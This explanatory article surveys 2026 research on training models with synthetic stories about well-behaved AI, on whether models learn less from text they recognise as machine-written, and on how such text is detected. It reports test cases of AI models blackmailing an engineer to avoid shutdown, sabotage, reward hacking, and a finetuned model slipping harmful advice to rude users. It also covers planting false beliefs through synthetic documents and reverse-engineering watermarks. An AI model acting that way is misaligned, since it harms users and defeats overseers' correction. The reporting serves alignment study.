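# Making synthetic stories about AI characters indistinguishable from human-written text

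## Training stories about well-behaved AI, and why their origin might matter

Large language models acquire most of their knowledge and some of their behavior from their training text. In 2026, researchers at Anthropic, OpenAI and several smaller groups published experiments that took the unusual step of adding stories and articles, written by language models, in which AI characters behave well. They hope that a model trained on this material will come to behave like the characters in it. The generator model writes the stories, and the trained model learns from them. Synthetic provenance is the fact that a language model wrote a text, to the extent that this can be inferred from the text or the corpus around it. Some researchers suspect that a capable trained model will detect the synthetic provenance of its stories, and that the stories will then work less well or do harm. This is why some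 want to make the stories indistinguishable from human writing.

### How a model comes to have expectations about AI

A language model starts out as a program that predicts text. In pretraining, it receives a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). An algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. Training thus lowers the sum of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) over all the tokens in the corpus. Although this formula has no term for truth or authorship, who wrote a passage and why often helps to predict how it continues, so a model can predict better by using clues about both.

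This stage produces a base model, which has no settled character and continues whatever text it is given. After a line such as "You are an AI assistant", it continues the way texts about AI assistants tend to. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) use the term alignment prior for the distribution of aligned and misaligned behaviours that a base model draws from when a prompt casts it as a particular persona. ("Aligned" here means in keeping with what its developers and users intend.) For an AI persona, the prior comes from science fiction, journalism and research on how AI might go wrong. If most of that material shows AIs deceiving people or seizing power, the model may learn to associate AIs with such behaviour and then produce it when cast as one. Tice and colleagues call this self-fulfilling misalignment, after a 2025 essay by Alex Turner.

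Developers then turn the base model into an assistant through post-training, which usually means finetuning on sample conversations followed by reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards the model for good answers. These examples cannot cover every situation. In *Teaching Claude Why*, an account of safety training at Anthropic, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) think such gaps explain why Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a test scenario to avoid a shutdown. Nearly all the models' safety training had consisted of plain chat, but the test had them using tools on their own. They suggest that the model treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and fell back on what AIs do in such stories. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often in a sabotage test when the prompt gave the AI another name. It still misbehaved fairly often under the name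 Claude, so the safety-trained character was at best a partial protection.

### Midtraining and synthetic document finetuning

If the problem is the prior, one remedy is to change the text that forms it. Midtraining is a stage between general pretraining and assistant training in which developers use a smaller, more carefully chosen body of text. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) call this stage alignment midtraining when the text concerns the facts, rules or motives that should guide the model later. Such text looks like ordinary documents rather than chats between a user and an assistant.

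Synthetic document finetuning (SDF) is further training on machine-written documents in the style of ordinary pretraining text. Researchers have often used it to plant facts in a model, by training it on news articles, textbook passages, scripts and other documents that all take an invented fact for granted. The experiments in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) used 10,000 documents per fact. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) describes earlier work that used SDF to deliberately build misbehaving models for study. SDF can overlap with midtraining, because SDF refers to a kind of training data and midtraining to a stage in the training schedule. Anthropic's researchers do both when they apply SDF to a base model before finetuning it on chat.

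To produce these documents, Claude lists about a hundred document types, divides them into several thousand subtypes, and drafts several documents for each subtype. A fresh instance of Claude rewrites every draft, and a last step scores the results and discards the poor ones.

Documents that a model trains on before the chat stage can affect how the assistant behaves after it. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with two copies of a small base model, Llama 3.1-8B, both finetuned on the same chats expressing preferences among cheeses, such as cream cheese over Brie. Before that, one copy had trained on documents that explained these preferences by a liking for affordable things, and the other on documents that explained them by a liking for American things. The first copy went on to prefer cheaper items in art, transport and fashion, while the second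 took more pro-American positions on politics. The chats were consistent with either explanation, so the difference came from the earlier documents. The same method, using documents on self-preservation and related themes followed by matching chat training, cut the rate of harmful actions in tests of AI agents from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in another.

### What the experiments found

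Tice and colleagues ran the first controlled study of whether writing about AI shapes an AI's behavior. They trained models of 6.9 billion parameters, each on 500 billion tokens of web text and 50 billion tokens of midtraining data. For two of the models, about 1% of this data was synthetic documents, which ranged from research papers and lecture transcripts to science fiction passages and film plots. One model's documents showed AIs taking the misaligned option, and the other's showed AIs taking the aligned option. To measure the effect, the team had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 write 4,174 questions based on texts about AI safety, each offering an AI two courses of action. The synthetic documents covered the same scenarios as the 2,671 questions based on articles and podcasts. The other 1,503 questions were based on a textbook and had no matching documents. The figures below give the share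 of misaligned choices.

| Training data | Article questions | Textbook questions | Article questions after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Web text with most writing about AI removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Web text plus misaligned-AI documents | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Web text plus aligned-AI documents | 9% | 6% | 9% |

The last column applies when the prompt asks for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. Without that prompt, the post-trained figures were 35% for ordinary web text and 13% with the aligned documents, so post-training narrowed the gap from 36 points to about 22 but did not remove it. The third row is strange because the model trained on bad examples ended up better behaved than the one trained without them. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad conduct may make that conduct easier for post-training to target.

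There are reasons for caution. The questions are multiple choice, and 45% is not far from what guessing would give. The models were small, there was one training run per condition, and post-training did not include RL. More importantly for this report, two mixes made only of stories did substantially worse than the main documents. These stories included public-domain novels rewritten to add a kindly AI, such as *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion. They may have done worse because most of the words in a story describe plot and scenery, or because the main documents resembled the test.

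Anthropic had better results with fiction. Kutasov and colleagues first trained a base model on 14 million tokens of clearly fictional stories about an AI that acts in line with Claude's constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should think and behave. They then finetuned it on generic chat and compared it with a model that had skipped the stories. The stories were not about blackmail or sabotage, yet the model trained on them took misaligned actions significantly less often in tests that tempted it to do either. A later set of about 12,000 stories (30 million tokens) showed characters with what the researchers call good mental health. These characters set boundaries, manage self-criticism and keep calm in hard conversations, and the narration follows their thinking. Adding this set to the earlier documents reduced misalignment by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. The best combination,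 a large body of constitution documents with an emphasis on positive stories, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In separate runs on a smaller model, the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through RL.

A company ran these tests on its own models, and the researchers say they do not know which features of the stories matter. The psychological content may be essential, or any stories about a kind AI might be enough.

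In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, Korbak, Raymond and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) got a largely negative result. They trained a model about the size of o4-mini, a small reasoning model, on 230,000 of the aligned-AI documents from Tice and colleagues, about 340 million tokens. They trained a second copy on the same quantity of misaligned-AI documents and a third on neither. All three then went through reasoning-focused post-training, without any safety training that might mask the effect. On the original multiple-choice questions, the three copies came out in the expected order, with smaller gaps than before. On seven chat tests, the first two copies mostly scored alike, and both did at least as well as the third. This suggests that any benefit came from training on text about alignment and had little to do with how the AIs in the documents behaved. On tests where the model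 acts as an agent, the averages did not differ significantly.

So the method seems to work near the situations that the documents describe, and less dependably further away. Baines and colleagues found it fragile in another way, testing models of up to 110 billion parameters with up to a billion tokens of midtraining. They trained a model on documents about AI clerks who assign ships by the rules of a charter, then finetuned it on examples in which following the charter and saving money led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. This fell to 13% when the team changed 2% of the finetuning examples to favour saving money. Anthropic's better results may be partly due to richer documents and to later training that reinforced the same behaviour, but nobody has isolated the cause.

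### The worry about provenance

None of the three main studies varied who wrote the documents. They compared machine-written text with no such text, or with machine-written text carrying the opposite message, so a disappointing result could have many causes besides origin. The case that origin matters rests mostly on argument. *Alignment pretraining could backfire* (2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that a capable model should have little trouble recognising the good examples as fabricated, because they are machine-written, no other text in the corpus refers to them, and language models are good at inferring from a text's style who or what produced it. The model could then learn less from the stories because their features mark them as unreliable, which is known as discounting. However, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, found that the apparent credibility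 of synthetic documents made little difference to how well models absorbed the facts in them. The model could also draw conclusions about the people who planted the stories and come to mistrust them.

### Fictional, synthetic and false

The word "fabricated" conflates three properties that a text can have separately. A text is fictional if it presents itself as invented, synthetic if a language model wrote it, and false if it states something untrue as fact.

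| Text | Fictional | Synthetic | False |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person's novel about a robot | yes | no | no |
| A machine-written outline for a film about an honest AI | yes | yes | no |
| A machine-written news feature about a study that never took place | no | yes | yes |
| A machine-written, accurate essay on Claude's constitution | no | yes | no |
| A person's hoax | no | no | yes |

Korbak and colleagues used data that contains counterparts to both the film outline and the news feature. They describe the whole collection as fictional scenarios, but a model would have to infer that the news feature is invented.

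Anthropic's first set of stories was openly fictional and still changed behaviour, so a developer need not present a story as a true report. The developer can hide that a machine wrote the story while still presenting it as fiction. Attributing the story to an invented human author, however, would be a false claim about its origin. Anthropic's instructions for its constitution documents avoid this by telling the generator model to leave out author names and dates.

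### Three observers

A text is indistinguishable from human writing only relative to a particular observer, who cannot tell the two apart better than chance. For training stories, that observer could be a human reader, who judges one story or a handful at a time. It could also be a detector, a program that uses measurable features of the wording to estimate whether a machine wrote a text. The third possibility is the model being trained, which processes every story in the corpus and may come from the same family as the model that wrote the stories.

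A story that passes as human-written with a person, a detector or the model trained on it may not pass with the other two. Anthropic's document instructions forbid the names Chen, Sarah and Emily, among others, to avoid repetition. A reader who meets one Dr Chen has no reason to be suspicious, but a model that learns to predict names across 12,000 stories can detect that Chen appears too often. Similarly, an edit that gets a story past a detector might leave phrasing that a person finds odd.

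*Story Imprinting* (2026) suggests that a model can learn a pattern from its training stories that readers would easily miss. The researchers finetuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 synthetic stories about people giving advice. In 100 of them, the adviser began slipping harmful suggestions into the advice after being insulted. The finetuned model did the same in 16% of conversations where the user turned rude, and in none where the user was polite. Someone who checked 20 of the 6,000 stories at random would have had about a 70% chance of finding no sabotage.

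A trained model might also be able to tell synthetic stories from human ones and still learn equally from both. A reader or a detector can show that the text contains clues to its origin, but only an experiment on the trained model can show whether those clues change what it learns.

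## Whether a model learns less from text it can tell is synthetic

For a model to discount synthetic text, three things must be true. Its activations must represent the difference between synthetic and human-written text. Its earlier training must have taught it that text with synthetic features is less useful for predicting other text. And training on a synthetic text must change the model less than training on the same content without those features would.

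Researchers can test each condition separately. They can check whether a model represents the difference by asking it to rate documents, or by training a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's activations. They can check whether a model can learn to link a feature with unreliability by building training data in which the feature goes with false statements. They can check whether the model then changes less by training one copy on text with the telltale features and another on the same content without them, then comparing their behavior.

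A model that discounts a text might still recite it perfectly, because training makes a model better at predicting a document's words whether or not the document is reliable. Discounting would instead reduce the text's influence on everything else the model says. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov et al., 2023) calls this influence "internalisation". For example, a model has internalised the sentence "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" if it tells a visitor looking for the tower to go to Rome.

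### An experiment with two made-up sources

The idea that language models might discount text by its source comes from the same paper. A Wikipedia article helps to predict a great deal of other text, more than a post on the message board 4chan does. Since training rewards prediction, it might lead a model to internalise more from text that resembles Wikipedia. Krasheninnikov and colleagues invented two sources to test this without relying on anything the model had already learned about real websites.

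The researchers took 4,000 famous people and replaced most of their names with aliases, which were random strings such as "xyz". Definitions linked aliases to names, for instance xyz to Cleopatra, and each began with a tag, another random string that stood for its source. Separate training examples contained questions and answers about the aliases, such as what xyz did (queen). These answers always agreed with definitions that had the reliable tag and never with those that had the unreliable tag. If an unreliable definition linked abc to Socrates, for example, the answers about abc fitted somebody else. The researchers finetuned a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on this mixture.

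In a second stage, the model trained only on definitions of new aliases, some with the reliable tag and some with the other. This stage included no questions, so nothing rewarded the model for treating the tags differently. The researchers then asked the model about the new aliases. Over 20 repetitions, its answers matched the definition more often when the definition had carried the reliable tag, although it had learned to predict the wording of both kinds about equally well. The researchers describe the differences as small but significant. The gap was larger when they asked directly for the name behind an alias. They call the effect implicit meta-learning because ordinary training had changed how the model learned from later examples.

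The effect depended on how well the tag predicted accuracy. When each tag went with true and false definitions equally often, the model ignored the tags. When the tags matched the definitions' accuracy 95% of the time, it internalised false definitions with the reliable tag more than true ones with the unreliable tag. However, on the direct question about names, the model did better with a tag it had never seen than with the reliable one. The team could not explain this, and the reliable tag did better when they merged the two stages into one. If the result holds, a model discounts text in a given style only after learning from experience that the style is unreliable, not just because the style is unfamiliar.

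The researchers favor an explanation based on the direction in which each example changes the model's parameters. If a definition and the matching answers change them in similar directions, learning the definition also improves the answers. The team measured the cosine similarity between the two directions for new aliases, before the model had trained on them, and found that it was higher under the reliable tag. The explanation fits the results, but they do not claim to have proved it. They also considered whether the model stores everything and then ignores the unreliable definitions when it answers. Probes could not recover an alias's tag from the model's activations during a question, at least with the standard word order. In a summary from July 2024, Krasheninnikov concludes that this second explanation is wrong or incomplete as it stands. If so, the model learns less from unreliable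 definitions during training and does not need to reject them later.

It is hard to say how much of this applies to synthetic stories. The effect appeared in several model families and grew with model size, becoming noticeable at about a billion parameters, so today's much larger models might show more of it. But it weakened when the model processed more examples per update, and it mostly vanished when the name came before the alias in a definition. The researchers list their reliance on toy data as a limitation. More importantly, they created the link between tag and falsehood by hand, and nobody seems to have measured whether machine-written style predicts unreliability in real training corpora. The web contains machine-written spam, but developers also add machine-written text to their corpora because it is accurate and clear, so a model trained on both may learn no general rule.

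### Planting facts with documents that look synthetic

*Believe It or Not* used documents closer to those that developers actually use. Slocum and colleagues tested how deeply a model takes up facts from synthetic document finetuning. They wrote 24 false claims, ranging from the plausible to the absurd, including that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F (the usual figure is 350°F) and that gravity follows an inverse cube law. For each claim, they wrote a detailed account of a world in which it was true and had a generator model produce 40,000 documents set in that world, each roughly 500 tokens long, for a total of about 20 million tokens. They then finetuned Llama 3.3 70B, an assistant model with 70 billion parameters, on these documents and an equal number of ordinary web pages.

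The team says that a model believes a claim when it acts as if the claim were true. To test this, they asked the model about the claim directly and gave it tasks where the claim mattered only indirectly, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. They also had a second model argue against the claim for four turns. The model's belief in most of the claims held up well in these tests.

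To find out which features of the documents mattered, the researchers started with a poor set that contradicted the planned account in places, supported the claim only vaguely, and contained obvious signs of machine writing, such as the placeholder "[Name Here]". They had Claude revise the documents with a different aim each time. Removing the contradictions and making the support for the claim clearer and more direct each raised belief substantially. Making the documents more realistic had much less effect.

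Following the work of Krasheninnikov and colleagues, they then tested whether a document's credibility affects belief. They made three versions of their finished documents, one that attributed everything to well-known people and institutions, one with believable invented names, and one with no affiliations. Belief was the same in all three. Replacing technical language with plain language lowered belief on some tests, especially one that presented the true and false accounts side by side. Those accounts were highly technical, so the plainer documents may have prepared the model less well for that test. The rewriting also made many documents more generic. For both reasons, the drop is weak evidence that models defer to expert-sounding prose.

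Variety made a clearer difference. The researchers kept the total at 40,000 documents but varied the number of distinct prompts used to generate them, down to paraphrases of a single account. This hardly affected answers to direct questions, but models trained on more varied documents used the claim far more often in the indirect tasks. Varying the authors, settings and formats of synthetic stories might therefore improve results even if the trained model can still recognize every story as machine-written.

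These findings conflict less than they seem to with those of Krasheninnikov and colleagues. In the alias experiment, a source influenced the model because its definitions helped predict other training examples. Forty thousand consistent documents also help predict one another, and their consistency may outweigh any stylistic signs of fabrication. That would explain why contradictions did more harm than placeholders, though Slocum and colleagues did not test this explanation.

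### Recognising a document and learning from it anyway

The model that learned from these documents could tell they were synthetic. When the researchers showed 40 of them to the original Llama model, it rated those on most topics as highly synthetic, often nearly as synthetic as copies with a warning at the top. Knowing about the method did not help the model resist either. When the researchers first trained a model on 40,000 paraphrases of a blog post explaining SDF, it believed the false claims they later planted just as readily. Even a header declaring each document synthetic and false reduced belief only in the most absurd claims.

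Models sometimes learned more from documents that looked more synthetic. The standard procedure includes a revision step, partly to remove signs of machine writing. One round of revision increased belief in the claims, even though Claude 4 Sonnet rated the revised documents as more synthetic than the drafts. After training, the model rated documents on its training topic as more realistic than it had before, and for some plausible claims, as more realistic than ordinary web pages.

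The researchers offer two possible explanations. The model may not assess a document's realism at all during training, or it may detect the realism without this affecting what it learns. In either case, a document's lack of realism would not reduce how much the model learns from it, at least for this model and these claims.

These comparisons show that a model can learn a great deal from text it recognises as synthetic, but not how much more it would have learned from text it could not recognise. Removing "[Name Here]" from a document does not make it pass for human writing, and revision did little to change how synthetic the documents seemed to the original Llama model. The comparisons were therefore between more and less obviously synthetic documents, and the trained model could probably identify most of them as synthetic.

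Whether models resisted a claim depended on its content. Their belief in claims that contradicted basic knowledge, such as the one about gravity, was brittle. A model might use the inverse cube law to solve a physics problem and then call it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Probes could also distinguish most of the planted falsehoods from true statements, but not the most plausible ones. Documents on every topic came from the same pipeline, so their origin cannot explain why models accepted some claims and resisted others.

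Llama's activations may carry a trace of whether it learned a claim from synthetic documents or elsewhere. To stop the probes from relying on such a trace, the researchers had also planted true facts through synthetic documents. When they left these facts out, the probes caught more of the false claims. The researchers note that a future model could use the trace to infer that the associated facts are false, but they saw no sign of Llama doing so.

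### Later experiments

Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) extended these results to larger models in *Negation Neglect*. They finetuned models on documents that told a false story, such as the singer Ed Sheeran winning the Olympic 100 metres, while repeatedly warning that it was false. In a model of 397 billion parameters, the average rate of belief in the false claims rose from 2.5% to 88.6%, although the model recognised the claims as false when it read the same documents in a prompt. According to a news report, *LLMs believe false statements even after explicit warnings that they're false*, the effect persisted when the documents were presented as fiction or came from a debunked conspiracy website. This is strong evidence against the idea that a model learns less from text it recognises as unreliable.

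Whether the result will last is less clear. A LessWrong commenter on *Negation Neglect* argues that SDF evidently works for surprising reasons and so may stop working in future models. The trend across existing models gives this little support. Slocum and colleagues planted claims in models from 1 to 72 billion parameters, and the larger models believed them at least as strongly as the smaller ones. Letting a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model reason longer before answering also made almost no difference. But the researchers note that current training may not teach models to question their own beliefs, and that later training might.

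These tests may also not measure belief at all. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* reports that applying SDF to a model that is already an assistant, as Slocum and colleagues did, makes the model start to treat unrelated fictions as real. After such training, one 14-billion-parameter model gave Harry Potter a 55% chance of being real, up from 1%. If a model has become credulous about everything, its acceptance of the planted claim is weaker evidence that it believes that claim in particular.

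Two findings limit this worry. When the same researchers trained a base model on the documents and then made it into an assistant, it accepted the documents' invented entities almost completely and showed almost none of the wider credulity. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* decoded an SDF model's activations into words and found that the model still represented false claims as false, except for the one it had been trained on. So the models do seem to learn the content of the documents specifically. The effect on behaviour was weaker when the documents came before assistant training. The documents in the base-model experiment described an AI that cares about animal welfare, and the resulting assistant scored 46 out of 100 for this trait, compared with 29 for a control and 66 for a model trained on the documents after assistant training. Story training usually happens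 at the base-model stage, so tests that apply it to finished assistants may overstate its effect.

The most troubling follow-up is *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), which studies reward hacking, in which a model games the test that decides its reward instead of doing the task. Models that learn to do this in RL can become misaligned much more broadly. A prompt stating that hacking is acceptable during training can prevent this broader misalignment. Jose and Stastny tested whether training on documents beforehand could also prevent it. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents, roughly 200 million tokens, that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws in their tests.

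By the usual measures, the model accepted the idea. It spoke well of reward hacking, defended this view when challenged and approved of its own hacks. But after RL taught it to hack, it was more misaligned than a model that had also learned to hack but had never seen the documents. Repeated runs with the documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on a combined measure of misalignment, and runs without them scored between 0.25 and 0.36. The prompt, by contrast, worked on a model that had not seen the documents.

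Two results suggest that the model was not discounting synthetic text in a way ordinary tests had missed. In a further experiment, synthetic documents linking reward hacking to particular ethical positions did steer the model, which adopted those positions once it had learned to hack. And a model that merely discounted the first set of documents should have ended up no different from one that had never trained on them, but this one ended up worse. Jose and Stastny suggest that documents can create a new association but have trouble overriding an old one, and may even strengthen it. Developers who use stories to weaken the link between AI and bad conduct could also struggle, because that link is an old association too, and making the stories harder to recognize as synthetic would not obviously help.

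### From facts to characters

Nearly all of this evidence concerns facts, and a story about a well-behaved AI does not require the model to accept one. An openly fictional story contains nothing to disbelieve, but the model may still come to expect AIs to behave that way, or learn how to act when it plays one. A reader can admire a novel's hero without believing he existed, and the openly fictional stories that improved Claude's conduct suggest that something similar is possible for a model.

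This could make stories less vulnerable to discounting than false facts are, but it also gives them another way to fail. In *Believe It or Not*, the only intervention that completely blocked belief was training the model on chats in which an instruction told it to pretend the claim was true. Without the instruction, the trained model answered as if it had never learned the claim. The researchers think the training changed how the model plays a role but not its normal character. A model might likewise learn to write kind AI characters very well without becoming kinder itself. The problem would then be the gap between the character and the assistant, so human-written stories would have it too.

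The projects also differ in scale. Tice and colleagues used billions of tokens of synthetic documents, far more than the 20 million used to plant each fact, and a corpus that large gives a model more opportunity to learn the marks of a style. Scale matters less for Anthropic's two sets of stories, which were roughly as large as the document sets in the fact experiments, where recognition made little difference. Synthetic text also made up half of the training data in the fact experiments but about 1% in those of Tice and colleagues, where the documents competed with much more human writing about AI.

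### The missing experiment

As of October 2026, there appears to be no published experiment in which models were trained on disguised and undisguised versions of the same stories. Such an experiment would directly test whether a model learns less from stories it can tell are synthetic.

Such an experiment might start with about 12,000 synthetic stories, as many as in Anthropic's later set. One copy of a base model would train on the originals. Another would train on versions that keep the plots and the AI characters' conduct and reasoning but remove the features that reveal the stories are synthetic. Before training, the researchers would have to check that a probe on the base model can distinguish the originals from human fiction but cannot distinguish the disguised versions from human fiction.

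Disguising synthetic stories often makes them more diverse, because it varies their names and phrasing, and diversity by itself improved learning in the fact experiments. A third copy of the model should therefore train on stories that are rewritten just as much and are just as varied, but keep their telltale features. If it did as well as the copy trained on disguised stories, the benefit would come from the rewriting, not the concealment. A smaller set of stories that people wrote from the same outlines would show whether the disguise had removed anything useful.

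All the copies would then go through identical assistant training and face situations that the stories do not describe. Suppose that 30% of actions are misaligned without any stories, 15% with disguised stories and 18% with undisguised ones. The undisguised stories would have reduced misalignment by 12 points instead of 15, which is 20% less. Detecting that 3-point gap with 80% probability, at the usual 5% significance level, takes about 2,400 test conversations per version. It also takes many training runs, since results differ between runs of the same recipe. Jose and Stastny's scores for hacking models without the documents span 11 points on their scale, so a single run per version, as in much of the existing work, could easily show a 3-point gap by chance.

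A null result would be more informative if the researchers prepared some copies of the model differently. Before training these copies on the stories, they could train them on a corpus in which machine-written documents are usually wrong and human-written ones usually right, much as Krasheninnikov and colleagues did with their tags. If disguising the stories made no difference even to these copies, discounting would probably not be a problem for stories of this kind. If disguise helped only these copies, its value to a developer would depend on how reliable the machine-written text in the rest of the training corpus is.

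## What gives machine-written stories away, and how it is measured

Some features that give away synthetic stories are visible in a single sentence, such as a word that models overuse, and others are visible in the plot. Others appear only when someone compares many stories or looks for traces of a story elsewhere in the corpus.

### Words and sentences

The most familiar signs are words that language models overuse. For *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) paid people to judge whether English non-fiction articles were machine-written, as half of them were, and to explain their answers. Five readers who often used language models in their own writing relied most on words such as "vibrant", "crucial" and "testament". They also noticed formulaic structure, including vague and optimistic conclusions, and a tendency to write "notes" or "explains"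 instead of "says".

The true-positive rate is the share of machine-written texts that such an observer correctly flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of human-written texts flagged by mistake. Neither means much alone, since someone who flags everything has a true-positive rate of 100%. On 60 articles, half of them by GPT-4o, the five experienced readers averaged 92.7% true positives and 3.3% false positives. Four readers who seldom or never wrote with language models averaged about 57% and 52%, close to guessing, although they felt confident. They treated any fancy word as a sign of a machine and expected machines to make more grammatical mistakes than people, when in fact they make fewer.

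The majority vote of the study's five experienced readers was wrong on only one of the 300 articles. It flagged none of the 150 human-written ones, though a true false-positive rate of up to 2% would be consistent with that result. Pangram, a commercial detector, did about as well. But the articles were short, the models dated from 2024, and vocabulary clues go out of date quickly. One of the five readers caught 97% of GPT-4o's articles but only 80% of Claude's, because they had learned the words typical of OpenAI's models but not of Anthropic's.

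Many automatic detectors use perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. For a text of T tokens, it is exp(−(1/T) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)), so it is low when the model assigns the tokens high probabilities. Machine-written text often has low perplexity, but so does plain or conventional human prose. Schnell's *Who Wrote This?* (2026) recounts a 2023 test in which seven detectors wrongly flagged as machine-written, on average, 61.3% of 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for an English exam. The researchers traced much of the problem to the essays' low perplexity.

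Mistakes are a sign of human writing. *Experimental Narratives* (2023) compares very short stories about artificial humans written by crowd workers with ones written by GPT models of the time. The workers' stories were full of misspellings and other signs of haste, and many were poorly structured. They were also more likely to open in the middle of a problem, while the machine-written ones introduced the setting and characters first. Developers who discard the synthetic stories that score lowest for quality, as Anthropic does with its documents, may therefore make the rest look less like ordinary human writing.

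### Plot and character

Wording is easier to change than plot, because changing the plot means restructuring the story. *StoryScope* (Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2026) tested how much plot and characters alone reveal about whether a machine wrote a story. The researchers took 10,272 short stories from published books and had a model infer a writing prompt from each. Five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, then wrote their own stories from the same prompts. Including the originals, the collection has 61,608 stories averaging about 4,750 words, with six versions of nearly every premise.

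To find out how the versions differed, the team had GPT-5.1 write structured summaries of 600 of the stories, compare the versions of each premise, and propose multiple-choice questions that would tell them apart. One question was how often the story jumps across time, on a scale from 1 to 5. Merging duplicates left 304 questions, which Gemini 3 Flash answered for every story, and some of the differences between versions were large.

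| Feature of the story | Human-written | Machine-written |
|---|---|---|
| The narrator explains the theme | 52% | 77% |
| There are no subplots | 57% | 79% |
| The protagonist's choices resolve the plot | 46% | 69% |
| The protagonist is morally ambivalent | 59% | 38% |
| Bodily sensations convey emotion | 38% | 81% |
| The text names emotions outright | 29% | 8% |
| The text refers to specific works or authors | 47% | 24% |
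| The narrator addresses the reader | 28% | 7% |

Machine-written stories also kept more closely to chronological order. Individual models have their own habits too. Claude's stories, for example, escalated less than those from any other source and tended to end quietly.

The team trained a classifier on the answers to the 257 questions unrelated to style, and it reached a macro-F1 score of 93.2%. Using only the 47 style questions gave 85.8%, and using all the questions gave 96.0%. The F1 score for a class combines the share of its stories that the classifier finds with the share of stories given that label that actually belong to the class. Macro-F1 averages the scores for the human and machine classes. Because there were five machine-written stories for each human one, a classifier that labeled every story "machine" would score about 45%.

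Classifiers that worked directly on the text did better still. ModernBERT, a small language model finetuned on labelled stories, scored 99.9% even though it read no more than 512 tokens of each. Binoculars, a detector that judges texts by their predictability and had no training on these stories, scored only 55.9%. Detecting machine-written fiction thus seems easy with thousands of labelled examples from the same generators and hard without them. A model trained on the synthetic stories falls between these two cases, because it isn't told which stories are synthetic but has far more human writing to compare them with than any detector in the study had.

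The comparison may exaggerate the difference between human and machine writing. The human stories had gone through a publisher, while the machine-written ones came straight from a prompt, so revision and selection could explain some of the gap. Amateur stories might be harder to distinguish from machine-written ones, or might differ from them in other ways.

Stories about well-behaved AI probably show some of these habits more strongly than the stories in *StoryScope* did, because they have to make good conduct clear. This encourages the narrator to state the lesson and keeps the AI heroes from being very ambivalent. A person commissioned to write such stories would face the same pressure. An observer might therefore mistake a didactic human story for a synthetic one, or correctly guess that a story is synthetic from its purpose alone.

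### Repetition across the corpus

Some patterns in machine-written stories become noticeable only when many stories are compared. In *Echoes in AI*, Xu, Jojic and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 the opening of a very short Franz Kafka story in which a man hurrying to the station asks a policeman the way. Kafka's policeman tells him to give up and turns away. None of GPT-4's 100 continuations resembled this. The policeman told the man to take the second left in 50 of them and the second right in 18, and 16 mentioned a bakery.

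Xu and colleagues measure such repetition with what they call the Sui Generis score. They divide a story into segments of 30 or 50 words, cut it off after each segment and have a language model continue it 20 times from every cut. Let pᵢⱼ be the share of continuations from cut j that contain an event like the one in the later segment i. The score of segment i is then

SGᵢ = −Σⱼ λʲ log pᵢⱼ / Σⱼ λʲ, with λ = 0.9 and j running from 1 to i − 1.

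A segment scores high if the model seldom produces the same event. Cuts early in the story get more weight, because an event the model produces from very little context is more clearly a habit.

In Xu and colleagues' test on 100 stories and plot summaries, the human-written texts scored significantly higher than those by GPT-4 or LLaMA-3. Events in LLaMA-3's stories also kept appearing in GPT-4's continuations, which matters for the idea of using several generator models. The machine-written stories returned to predictable events sooner after a surprise, which the researchers connect with rushed endings that leave the suspense unresolved. Computing the score for a 500-word story takes 910 calls to a language model and costs about $7. Scoring 12,000 stories of that length would cost about $84,000, so a developer would probably score only a sample.

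The machine-written stories in *StoryScope* also lack variety, although each model wrote from thousands of different prompts. *StoryScope* ranked all the stories by how unusual their combination of narrative features was, and 24.7% of the human stories fell in the rarest tenth, compared with 7.1% of the machine-written ones.

Names are the simplest case of mode collapse, a generator's tendency to repeat the same few names, phrases and plots. In May 2026, researchers at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, reported that "Sarah Chen" occurred 439,000 times in the synthetic documents they had generated, mostly with Claude. They began adding randomly generated names to the generator's prompt, along with a list of names and phrases to avoid. Random names can also give the stories away, because if a program draws them evenly from a list, rare surnames will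 appear as often as Smith.

Ordinary training pushes a model to learn such regularities. If "Chen" follows "Sarah" in most synthetic stories and almost nowhere else, a model can predict the surname better if it has already classified the story as synthetic from its other features.

### Watermarks and missing context

A watermark is a signal that a generator's developer deliberately adds to its output. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) describes a scheme that divides the vocabulary into a green list and a red list at each step, based on the preceding tokens, and makes the generator favour green tokens. Readers usually notice nothing, but a program that has the rule can count the green tokens. If half the tokens in ordinary text are green by chance, and 60% are green in a watermarked story of 2,000 tokens, the story has 1,200 green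 tokens instead of about 1,000, an excess of nearly nine standard deviations.

Someone who doesn't know the watermark's rule may be able to work out part of it. In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023), Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues estimated a green list from watermarked text alone, accurately enough to make the watermark's detector fail almost completely. A model trained on millions of watermarked tokens might learn the same preferences, though their experiment, which simulated an attacker, did not test this. A developer can turn off the watermark in its own generator, but if it pays for access to another company's model, it may not know whether the text is watermarked.

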